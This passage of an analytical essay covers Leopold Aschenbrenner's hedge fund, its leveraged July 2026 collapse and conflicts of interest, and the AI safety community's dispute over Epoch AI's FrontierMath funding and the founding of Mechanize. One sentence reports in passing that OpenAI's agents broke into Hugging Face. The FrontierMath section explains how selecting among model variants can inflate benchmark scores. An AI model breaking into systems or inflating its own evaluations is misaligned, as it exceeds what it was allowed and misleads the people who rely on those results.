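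Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September Washington announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments have not agreed to limit anything, so Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty still stand. But he expected serious bargaining only after one side had clearly won, and the two governments have started talking before that point.

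If the talks ever lead to limits on AI, inspectors could count the largest data centres, because a site that uses a gigawatt of power is hard to hide. Checking what researchers were running inside would be much harder, and Aschenbrenner expects a country that cheated this way to gain a decisive lead of months.

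## What happens when AGI forecasters invest in their own forecasts?

Aschenbrenner began investing based on his predictions within months of publishing them. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, pools money from wealthy people and institutions, and can borrow to buy more shares or bet that a share price will fall. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who tracks the fund's regulatory filings, puts its first sale to investors on 1 November 2024.

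The first backers of Aschenbrenner's fund were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, and the founders of Stripe, Patrick and John Collison. All but John Collison later invested in Mechanize too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, puts their early backing at roughly $225 million. Aschenbrenner has written that the fund launched with a little over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a mocking but detailed account of his 24 November letter to investors. The larger figure may include money that arrived after the launch.

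Carl Shulman, the fund's director of research, was already Aschenbrenner's partner when it launched, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German share-tip site. For most of the fund's life, its investment team was two analysts, an economist, a research director and a risk manager, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. Shulman therefore probably had some influence over what the fund bought, but neither article describes how much.

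### The bets and the returns

Aschenbrenner predicted ever larger data centres in his essay, so he invested in companies that supply them. These included the memory makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, the power supplier Bloom Energy, and CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power. He also invested in cryptocurrency miners that were converting their sites to AI. Such companies can do well whichever laboratory builds the best model. He also held short positions, which gain when a share price falls, in software and outsourcing firms that he expected AI to replace.

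The strategy was very profitable until July 2026. The Straits Times reports a gain for 2026 of 270 per cent through May, after fees, and IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports 439 per cent through June. The table combines those figures with the German article's return for 2025 and the losses Aschenbrenner later reported. The returns for June and for August and September are calculated from the other figures.

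| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% | $293 |
| January to May 2026 | +270% | $1,084 |
| June 2026 | +46% | $1,579 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $521 |
| August and September 2026 | +6% | $552 |

At the end of September, the earliest investors still had more than five times their money, but anyone who joined at the end of June had about a third of their money left. Most of the fund's money arrived after the launch. The fund began 2026 with a little over $4 billion, whereas a 193 per cent return would have turned even $225 million into only about $660 million.

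### How big was it?

Press reports of the fund's peak size range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, gives the lowest figure. CNBC reported $24 billion on the day of the sale to Citadel, in Faber (2026), *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, and later reported $45 billion. Some of the lower figures may be out of date, since the fund grew by nearly half in June.

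The $45 billion figure probably overstates what investors owned. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes it as capital, but the German article explains that it included loans and private stakes. Freedom Bunker's summary of Aschenbrenner's letter implies that investors' own capital reached almost $40 billion at the end of June.

Investors' capital at the peak can be checked against the loss. Roytburg reports that the fund survived with $10 billion. If that was what remained after a 67 per cent loss, investors had about $30 billion at the start of July. If they had started with $40 billion, they would have had $13 billion left, which also fits later reports of "more than $10 billion". Their capital at the peak was therefore most likely between $30 billion and $40 billion.

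### What borrowing did in July

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, an exposure of four times their capital. If the shares fall by 17 per cent, they are worth $332. The investor still owes $300, so only $32 of the original $100 is left, a loss of about two thirds.

The investor's position is also much riskier now, because the $332 of shares is more than ten times the remaining $32 of capital. To get back to four times, the investor would have to sell $204 of shares. Lenders force such sales through margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral, when prices are already falling.

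| Fall in shares | Capital lost at 1× exposure | At 1.6× | At 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 40% |
| 17% | 17% | 27% | 68% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | All of it, plus debts |

Several reports put the fund's leverage at three or four times, but that cannot describe its whole portfolio. At four times exposure, a 25 per cent fall would have wiped the fund out, and The Free Press reported that most of the AI shares Aschenbrenner favoured fell by more than 30 per cent in the second half of July. He wrote in his letter that the fund began the month with holdings worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions equal to its capital.

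Those numbers can easily account for the loss. If the fund's holdings fell by 35 per cent on average and the shares it had shorted rose by 11 per cent, it would lose 1.6 × 35 + 1 × 11 = 67 per cent of its capital. The short positions were supposed to protect the fund. Aschenbrenner's short position in the memory maker Micron, for example, should have offset some of the loss if all memory makers fell together. But Micron fell by about 30 per cent, while SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55 to 65 per cent. The software and outsourcing companies he had shorted rose by 30 to 50 per cent, so he lost money on those short positions as well as on his holdings.

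The press figure and the letter may both be right if they measure different things. Suppose the fund had $30 billion of capital, $10 billion of it in private stakes. An exposure of 1.6 times would mean $48 billion of holdings, including $38 billion of listed shares. Adding $30 billion of short positions to the listed shares gives $68 billion, or 3.4 times the $20 billion of capital outside the private stakes. This is a guess, but a lender would have good reason to calculate it that way, because the fund could not sell a private stake overnight to meet a margin call.

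By 22 July the fund had lost 31 per cent for the month. It then lost about half of what remained in little more than a week. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that rival traders had worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, expecting he would have to sell. His own sales pushed prices lower and brought more margin calls. He compared the episode to a bank run.

According to 张's *华尔街"AI股神"7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought about $16 billion of the listed positions held by Aschenbrenner's fund in under 36 hours. Citadel paid more than 10 per cent below the market price, so the discount alone cost investors at least $1.6 billion. The German article reports that the shares Citadel bought rose by 20 per cent or more on the day of the deal. Aschenbrenner had also agreed to sell $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares to investors led by Greenoaks and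 Sequoia, but he withdrew.

### From August to November

The fund returned to the market within a week with $400 million, Stanciuc reported on 6 August. Singh reported in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* that by 30 September the fund held $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and smaller stakes in data-centre and mining companies.

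About two thirds of the $1.58 billion the fund reported at that date was in call options. A call option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and it can multiply gains much as borrowing does. The holder can lose everything paid for the option but owes nothing more. The fund was therefore still making large bets, though it had given up bank loans. Among these holdings, SharonAI fell by 58 per cent in October and Nebius by 35 per cent, but the filing does not show whether Aschenbrenner had sold before then.

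Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in the largest stock-market flotation on record. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the offer price as $83 and the first day's close as $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all employee options and restricted shares. Just before the listing, Hedgeweek put the fund's stake at about $5 billion, roughly half the assets it managed. Aschenbrenner had bought the shares in an early 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $60 billion, and at the offer price they were worth 14.8 times what he had paid.

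Hedgeweek's article of the same day reported that he was discussing a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors, and was considering borrowing again and raising new money in 2027. The fund had grown from eight employees in June to about 30, and it was looking for a chief risk officer. Five days later he told investors that the fund had lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year. He wrote that it was taking no new money for now, though he might one day borrow again at lower levels. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, quotes his new rule: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

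### What the loss tests

Aschenbrenner blames the way he built the fund rather than his view of AI. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran reached a similar conclusion in August, according to Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). He thought the problem was how Aschenbrenner's conviction had affected the size of his positions.

They are right about July. Share prices fell, but Aschenbrenner did not identify anything that month that made AGI look further off, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same weeks. An investor who held the same shares without borrowing could have kept them through the fall and the rebound. A borrower has to stay solvent until the prediction comes true, and can go bankrupt before then even if they know exactly when AGI will arrive.

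The defence is weaker for the autumn. By late November SK Hynix had lost almost two thirds of its peak value, SanDisk more than 70 per cent and Kioxia 80 per cent. Someone who bought these shares at the end of June without borrowing would have lost about as much by November as Aschenbrenner's investors lost in July. Aschenbrenner had bought SK Hynix early enough that he would still have had a large profit, but its fall counts against his view that the price would keep rising. Borrowing explains the speed of the fund's losses better than it explains the whole decline.

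Even the autumn falls are weak evidence about AGI. Memory makers can lose money while AI advances quickly, for instance if they build too many factories or if better algorithms need less memory. In an example from Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, Anthropic's shares fell after one of its researchers announced in November that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

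The profits are equally poor evidence for Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast, including his prediction of when a machine will replace an AI researcher. He correctly predicted, sooner than most investors, that technology companies would build huge data centres and run short of memory. Someone who thought AGI was 30 years away could have predicted the same and made the same money.

The forecasts in his November letter will test him more directly. He expects Claude to have automated half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November 2027, with full superintelligence in 2028. He extrapolated those dates from curves fitted to recent data, but according to a note on the most important curve, nobody has ever rated a task at the top level. He also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He says other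 professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic.

### Hedging against fast AI

Someone who fears AI might still have a good reason to own AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value in situations where a donor's money would be most needed. If AI advances quickly, AI companies will probably be worth more, so the donor will have more to spend on safety when there is least time left.

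Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend on AI safety in five years. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. The donor can keep the money in safe bonds or buy AI shares, which in this example return slightly less on average.

| Investment | Money if AI is fast | Money if AI is slow | Average money | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
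| Bonds | $100m | $100m | $100m | 200 |
| AI shares | $150m | $40m | $95m | 245 |

One unit of good is what $1 million achieves when progress is slow. On average, the shares do 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 40 = 245 units of good, compared with 200 for the bonds, even though the shares earn less money. The donor loses money if progress is slow but gains it if progress is fast, when each dollar does three times as much good.

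The result depends on that factor of three. With these returns, shares are the better choice only if a dollar is worth more than 1.2 times as much in the fast world. A donor who thinks safety work needs years of preparation may reach the opposite conclusion, because extra money arriving in the last months before AGI might buy very little. That donor should spend now instead of investing.

Borrowing can also ruin the hedge. If loans doubled the fast-world payoff to $300 million but created a 60 per cent chance of a margin call that wiped out the fund before the payoff, the average in that world would be $120 million. Assuming that nothing survived in the slow world, the average good done would fall to 180, worse than bonds. Such a margin call happened in July 2026, during a year of very fast progress.

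AI shares may also fall in the scenario the donor is preparing for. Aschenbrenner's letter gives a 10 per cent chance that governments shut AI down completely after a catastrophe. He thinks stocks could fall by 80 per cent if that happens. A donor holding AI shares would then lose most of the money just as governments became willing to listen.

The profits of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund belong to its investors, who include the trading firm Jane Street. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jane Street had also lost money on its stake. Only the profits that Aschenbrenner or his clients chose to give away could serve as a mission hedge.

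### Does buying the shares speed AI up?

Buying listed shares gives the company no money, but it can help indirectly by raising the share price. If heavy buying lifts the price by 5 per cent, a company selling new shares that would have brought in $1 billion gets an extra $50 million. Companies that pay for data centres out of profits, as the largest ones mostly do, benefit much less.

Even a large fund is small next to the industry's spending. At the end of June the fund reported about $20 billion of American positions, judging by the size of its SanDisk stake and that stake's share of the total in HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. The four largest technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. That spending buys chips and buildings, whereas the fund's money mostly goes to other shareholders. If the fund's trading brought AI companies extra funds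 equal to 1 per cent of its positions, they would gain $200 million, or less than three hours of the four companies' planned spending.

Money invested privately usually reaches the company. If the $5 billion estimate of the Anthropic stake was close to its value at the offer price, the fund paid about $340 million for it. That is 0.3 per cent of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised around its listing. But Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so the money mattered more when the fund invested it. If the fund hadn't invested, another investor would probably have supplied the money. By the time of the listing, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

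Aschenbrenner's influence on other investors may well have mattered more than his own purchases. Investors searched his quarterly filings for the next good trade, and *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), a newsletter from the Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, offered readers a calculator for approximating his portfolio. When other investors copy a purchase or a sale, it has a larger effect on the price. His forced sale in July pushed down the shares of companies that needed to raise money for data centres, so the fund may have slightly slowed the building of AI that month.

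### Forecasts that move prices

SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50 per cent after the November letter, a 167-page argument for building more AI, spread online, according to the Hindustan Times. If the fund still held all the shares it had reported in September, and their price had not changed much since the middle of November, the rise was worth about $80 million to it.

The letter went to clients, and a stock analyst later posted it online, so the rise is no evidence that Aschenbrenner meant to move the price. Fund managers often praise what they own. But readers can no longer treat the forecast as disinterested. A forecaster with no investments might be embarrassed to lower an estimate, but Aschenbrenner could lose his clients billions of dollars by announcing that progress was slowing.

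Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* before the fund had made its first sale, so money cannot explain how he came by his views, though it might explain why he is slow to revise them. On 24 July, with the fund already down by about a third for the month, he invited clients to invest more on 1 August, according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). After the loss, he told them that opportunities were the best in the fund's history. He may have believed what he told clients both times, but a manager who no longer did would still have had good reason to say it.

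His portfolio gives him reason to accept moderate limits on AI but oppose a ban. He wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", because AI would still advance faster than share prices imply. He estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions.

### Private information

Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, on the weekend after the July collapse. They had met at the FTX Future Fund. In his letter, he assured investors that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that he now needs advance clearance to trade Anthropic's shares. He also disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, had been asking about July. Huxiu, citing the New York Times and Reuters, describes subpoenas to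 four banks about the timing of trades. The inquiry was at an early stage, and nobody had been accused of wrongdoing.

The marriage is the most visible of Aschenbrenner's connections, but Roytburg writes that he also held happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor can learn a good deal at such events without anyone breaking the law, for example from researchers' moods. But Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a person could pass on a laboratory's most important ideas in a one-hour call. Outsiders cannot tell whether an investor this close to the laboratories is forecasting better than they are or hearing things sooner. If he is hearing things sooner, his success is no reason to trust his forecasts about matters that nobody in the laboratories knows yet.

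The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel belongs to the same small circle. He shared an office with Aschenbrenner and has interviewed him. He invested in Mechanize and has interviewed two of its founders. A long, friendly interview helps a start-up hire engineers and find customers, and listeners need to know about an interviewer's stake to judge why the interviewer left a question out. An interviewer with a stake can still ask hard questions, and may understand the subject better for having studied the investment.

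Mechanize's founders have the most direct interest, since they own shares in a company that sells automation. Talk of a $1.5 billion deal with Google suggests those shares may have become very valuable. As with Aschenbrenner, the opinions came before the money, since Barnett had argued against delay before Mechanize launched. The founders' business advice deserves more suspicion than their philosophy, because when they urged laboratories to buy a few expensive training tasks instead of many cheap ones, they were recommending their own product. Their reasoning about wasted computing power may still be correct, and a laboratory can test it.

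### What disclosure would have to cover

American rules require large fund managers to report certain holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The reports do not have to include shares listed only abroad, private stakes, ordinary short positions or borrowing. Readers of Aschenbrenner's reports therefore could not see his fund's positions in SK Hynix, Kioxia and Anthropic, or the risk that nearly destroyed the fund.

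Even the disclosed positions could mislead. The Next Web, citing the New York Post, lists $5.6 billion of Micron among the fund's largest holdings at the end of June, but the letter describes Micron as a short position. Both may be accurate, because managers must report put options, which gain when a share falls, at the value of the underlying shares. Anyone who bought Micron shares to copy the fund may therefore have taken the opposite position.

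A forecasting institute has to decide for itself what its staff must disclose. Epoch AI publishes its funders and clients, which helps readers judge the institute's interests but not those of individual researchers. In early 2025, readers could not have learned from a list of Epoch's donors that three of its researchers were about to start a company that sold training tasks to AI laboratories. A useful rule would require staff to disclose planned businesses and job offers as well as shares, and would bar them from trading shortly before they publish results that could move a price. It would also make it harder for the institute to keep staff, because the people who understand AI best stand to earn the most by leaving.

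### Does a stake show sincere belief?

The best defence of forecasters who invest is that they lose money if they are wrong, which makes them harder to doubt than a commentator who predicts superintelligence by 2028 but keeps a conventional pension. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in March that Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his net worth into the fund. If so, he lost about two thirds of his net worth in July.

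A hedge fund manager has more reason than an ordinary investor to make large bets, though, because hedge funds usually take a share of clients' profits and do not repay their losses. His own investment weakens that incentive but does not remove it, since he had little to lose when he started and could become extremely rich if the bets succeeded.

The stake is also evidence of only some of Aschenbrenner's beliefs. It is strong evidence that he expects AI companies to earn far more than most investors expect, but much weaker evidence of whether he thinks alignment will succeed. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could still buy shares in memory-chip makers in 2026 and profit for four years, and no share pays out after human extinction. Forecasters can therefore earn little in markets by being right about the danger that AI safety researchers most want them to estimate.

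A sincere forecaster can still be wrong. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan lent to Aschenbrenner's fund, while Jefferies and Barclays declined. One executive who had turned him away told the Wall Street Journal that his unshakable confidence was itself the warning sign.

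## How did the AI safety community respond?

Epoch AI had lost the trust of some of its collaborators before Mechanize launched. In January 2025, mathematicians who had written problems for its FrontierMath benchmark learned that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu apologised on Epoch's behalf. Three months later he announced he was leaving for Mechanize, which would build training tasks for AI laboratories. Critics of the new company therefore had a recent reason to doubt what Epoch's staff told them.

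### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch had approached several possible funders, and Nat Friedman, a backer of Mechanize and Aschenbrenner's fund, had paid for a pilot. A LessWrong reader later estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

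The facts came out in stages. The table combines Epoch's account with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post where a contractor writing as Meemi made the complaint public.

| Date | What Epoch told the public | What it told the mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | It announced the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI | It had told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one |
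| 20 December 2024 | It thanked OpenAI for its "support", hours before OpenAI announced its o3 model | Nothing further, according to Meemi |
| January 2025 | OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions | It began contacting them individually |

OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). That score would mean less if OpenAI had been able to practise on them beforehand. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's summary of the LessWrong post (*OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, claimed that six contributors told her they had not known about OpenAI's access and would have reconsidered taking part, according to AiNews.

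Besiroglu wrote that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, but that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It could therefore have given them most of the warning they wanted.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had never seen a separate "hold-out" set of problems, which Epoch would use to check the company's scores. Epoch was still preparing that set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

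OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Several readers told Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

A company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a training method on 250 problems. If some versions are better than others, the scores help it find the better ones, and it can improve its models faster than if Epoch tested only the finished product. If all 20 are equally good and each solves 25 per cent of such problems on average, the luckiest will still score about 30 per cent. If the company reported that score, it would overstate its model's ability without having cheated.

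With a hold-out set of 50 problems, Epoch could have caught a large distortion, such as a model that had memorised answers, but not a score that was five points too high. A model that solves 25 per cent of such problems on average would usually solve between 7 and 18 of the 50, or 14 to 36 per cent.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because work on the problems seems to have begun only around September 2024. Some readers also thought the benchmark was worth having because the public could use it to see how fast AI was improving. Neither reply answers the complaint about consent, which is that some mathematicians helped an AI developer without knowing it and might have refused if Epoch had told them.

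Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It kept OpenAI as a client, and OpenAI was to own the harder problems it had since commissioned from Epoch. An Epoch employee said in the LessWrong discussion that a planned benchmark for computer use would probably stay private "to the extent this is feasible for us", but declined to commit to that. Epoch's promises did not cover what staff might do after leaving, which became the main complaint in April.

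### Anger, regret and calls to act

Dyos reported that Holly Elmore told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Barnett wrote that a prominent effective altruist had also called him a sellout and a traitor. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he said such reactions "frankly resemble the behavior of a cult", but he later conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument worse.

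Some of Barnett's critics thought he had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results to work against it. He replied that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had never mentioned slowing AI down. He thought it absurd that an employee should owe lasting loyalty to a past employer's donors.

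One reader agreed that nobody owes such loyalty for life, but thought people may owe it for a while. If an environmental group spent several years training a young lawyer who then went straight to a well-paid job at a timber company, the lawyer would have broken no contract, but many people would still feel that the lawyer had let the group down. The reader doubted that Barnett's move was similar enough to condemn him. Another reader pointed out that "meaningful use" could mean almost anything.

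Others expressed regret rather than anger. The blogger thezvi collected many of their comments in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said he had huge respect for the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see them join the race to AGI. He expected most people to lose out when their work was automated. Adam Scholl called full automation one of the most harmful aims anyone could pursue, and asked the founders whether they were simply unworried about existential risk.

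Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built evaluations for public benefit were using that experience to speed up AI. In December 2024 he had warned that some safety work, such as publishing tests of whether AI can do AI research, looked very much like an attempt to speed up that research. Besiroglu told him that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Ngo accepted that they were a less central example than he had implied, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for his point to hold.

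The day after the launch, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum warned of another Anthropic, meaning another company founded by people with ties to effective altruism that would end up making AI more capable. The contributor had asked the founders to explain in detail why their plan was safe, proposed a public debate, and urged better-qualified readers to approach them. The contributor also asked readers not to attack the three men personally.

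An Anthropic employee replied that the comparison was poor, because Anthropic's founders had said they wanted to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize hardly claimed to be altruistic. The stated motives do differ, but that does not show that the companies will have different effects. One commenter asked what further discussion could change, since Barnett had been arguing about AI risk on the forum for years. The founders had already heard the main objections and rejected them.

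Reactions grew sharper when Mechanize set out to automate software engineering first. In May 2025, forum writer Chris Leong wrote in his thread *Chris Leong's Quick takes* that the company was being even more irresponsible than people had thought. Automating software work could help AI improve itself. Barnett answered that he thought a rapid, software-driven takeoff was unlikely and that faster AI was probably good for the world anyway. Leong suggested that the real reason not to wait was the chance to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, who shared some of Leong's doubts, called this a straw man because Barnett had given other reasons.

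### Had Epoch been doing capabilities work all along?

One X user saw the launch as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to frontier AI development. Ben Landau-Taylor joked that Open Philanthropy was in effect giving its money to start-ups. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether Mechanize should pay Epoch if it used Epoch's benchmarks.

The evidence supports only part of this charge. Epoch has openly said that some of its projects may advance AI, and it built FrontierMath for an AI developer. Besiroglu and Erdil must also have done some planning for Mechanize while still at Epoch, because they announced the company before they left. But that does not show that Epoch chose its research to help them, or that they took its data. One forum writer claimed that the founders had "basically" used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up, but then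 withdrew any suggestion that Open Philanthropy knew, and could not find proof that the founders had worked on the start-up while at Epoch.

The day after Mechanize launched, Chris Leong argued that a forecasting institute like Epoch benefits from hiring people who disagree about AI risk, and from outsiders sharing information freely with them. Both become harder, he argued, if staff might use what they learn to start a company that speeds up AI. He called the founding of Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons" and expected Epoch to have more trouble finding funding because of it.

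### Epoch's answer

Epoch did not immediately comment when Fortune asked, but it reposted the launch announcement on X and wished the founders well. Some readers took this as an endorsement. It may have been politeness towards departing colleagues, though a neutral institute might have said nothing.

Jaime Sevilla said that he was staying at Epoch and would not join Mechanize. He thought society would be fully automated by about 2045, and that there was a 15 per cent chance AI would be bad for humans overall. He worried less about a violent takeover than about concentrated power or people gradually losing their influence. He preferred AI to spread widely as an ordinary technology, and opposed treating it like a weapon, for example through export controls.

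Habryka pointed out that only three months earlier Sevilla had written that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were worth preparing for. The two statements are compatible, since 15 per cent is a serious risk, but a donor who read the earlier one might well not have guessed that he wanted faster development.

Sevilla's remarks about his family caused the most argument. He said he selfishly wanted his friends and relatives to benefit from AI, and that ten years could make a big difference to the older ones. He said he would not wait 100 years even if doing so cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15 to 1 per cent, though he would seriously consider waiting if the risk fell a hundredfold.

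Some readers thought this violated effective altruism's commitment to treat everyone's welfare equally, or that someone whose work affects the whole world should not favour his own family. Others replied that nobody expects complete impartiality, and that Sevilla could help his relatives in this way only by helping everyone their age. The deeper disagreement was about how much future generations count. Almost everyone alive today would die before a century's delay ended, so people who care mainly about the living could reject such a delay without giving their own families special weight.

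Sevilla also insisted that his views were not Epoch's and that its staff held a range of opinions. He argued in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that people make better decisions, on average, when they know more about AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy agreed in principle, but asked how far to trust this when three unusually well-informed staff members had just made "an incredibly bad decision".

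Leong had expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money, but its main funder kept funding it. Epoch AI lists about $26.1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another supporter of work on existential risk, gave two grants totalling $646,000 that year. These grants do not show that the funders approved of Mechanize.

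### The case for the defence

Tao Lin, who had talked with the three founders of Mechanize over several years, said they had discussed AI safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote, adding that he and the founders had been allies in one context and no longer were. Other defenders said they had always regarded Epoch as a research institute that happened to interest safety researchers. They thought the founders were not to blame if outsiders mistook it for a campaign against dangerous AI.

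This argument has some merit, but Epoch had reason to know how its audience saw it. It asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. It could expect donors and applicants from a community worried about AI to assume that it shared some of their concerns.

One forum reader asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its outlook had changed since it raised them. In February 2023, Epoch had sought funding to last until September 2025, a period long enough for its leaders' views to change. Another reader asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently decided to focus on AI, would then owe refunds too. Epoch's donors had a weaker claim than people who pay for advocacy, because Epoch kept producing the forecasts and data they had paid for.

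People with very different views have used those data. Sevilla noted that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, a scenario that warns of catastrophe, rely heavily on Epoch's research, though he agrees with neither. Epoch's benchmarks also show how fast AI is progressing, which could help governments decide how urgently to act. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, all models together had solved only 17 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier by January 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra alone had solved nearly all the problems in a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

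Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, initially saw Mechanize as a step in the right direction because he wanted companies to build specialised tools instead of a general superintelligence. Ngo replied that the company's plan, which included long tasks without clear criteria for success, was among the least specialised he had ever heard. Mechanize's goal of automating every job supports Ngo's view, although its early business was narrower than its plan.

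The defenders are right that nobody has identified an explicit promise that the founders broke by starting Mechanize. Disappointed donors have better grounds to criticise how Epoch communicated than to call the founders dishonest. The mathematicians have a stronger complaint, because Epoch withheld a fact from them that could have changed their decision to take part.

### Could funders prevent another case?

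Leong's first proposal was to choose staff more carefully, since a job gives people skills and standing that they keep when they leave. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticises Manifund on similar grounds for giving a donation budget to someone who had left Epoch to start a capabilities company.

If a funder had asked about Epoch staff's views in early 2025, it would have learned Barnett's, though it could also have read them in his posts. Asking when Epoch was founded in 2022 would have been less useful. Sevilla says he grew sceptical only later, so an honest answer then would probably have reassured the funder.

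The main drawback of denying grants to sceptics is that people who depend on grants would stop admitting to doubts. The institute could also lose more good researchers than it would have lost to departures. Suppose 8 of its 20 researchers doubt that AI is very dangerous, and 3 of those 8 will leave to work on capabilities. Rejecting all 8 would prevent 3 departures but also remove 5 people who would have stayed. The institute would then have lost most of the people likely to notice when a forecast is too gloomy.

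Leong does not want everyone to agree, and said he might trust a diligent, honest and responsible person with views opposite to his own. Another forum reader suggested looking for traits such as a strong attraction to money. Looking for such traits fits the worry better than testing opinions does, but a funder would find them very hard to judge in an interview.

Rules about conflicts of interest could have done more. Requiring disclosure before mathematicians began work would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute, though OpenAI might then have refused to pay, leaving Epoch to find another sponsor or write fewer problems. A rule on outside businesses would not have stopped Besiroglu and Erdil from founding Mechanize, but it could have required them to step back from related research once they began planning the company, instead of staying for a month after they announced it.

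Derek Shiller noted that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic, which may distort their judgement even if they are honest. Disclosure would not solve this problem, and institutions face a version of it too. Epoch discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, a form of mission hedging. This may be sensible, but it also gives a neutral forecaster a financial interest in AI's success.

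A stricter remedy would bar staff from capabilities work for a time after they leave, much as some governments restrict the work of former officials. A one-year rule might have delayed Mechanize until the spring of 2026. The rough estimate made earlier was that the company brings full automation forward by about four days, so the rule would have postponed automation by four days at most. It might have done more for trust, because the founders' knowledge of which tasks models could almost do would have had time to go out of date.

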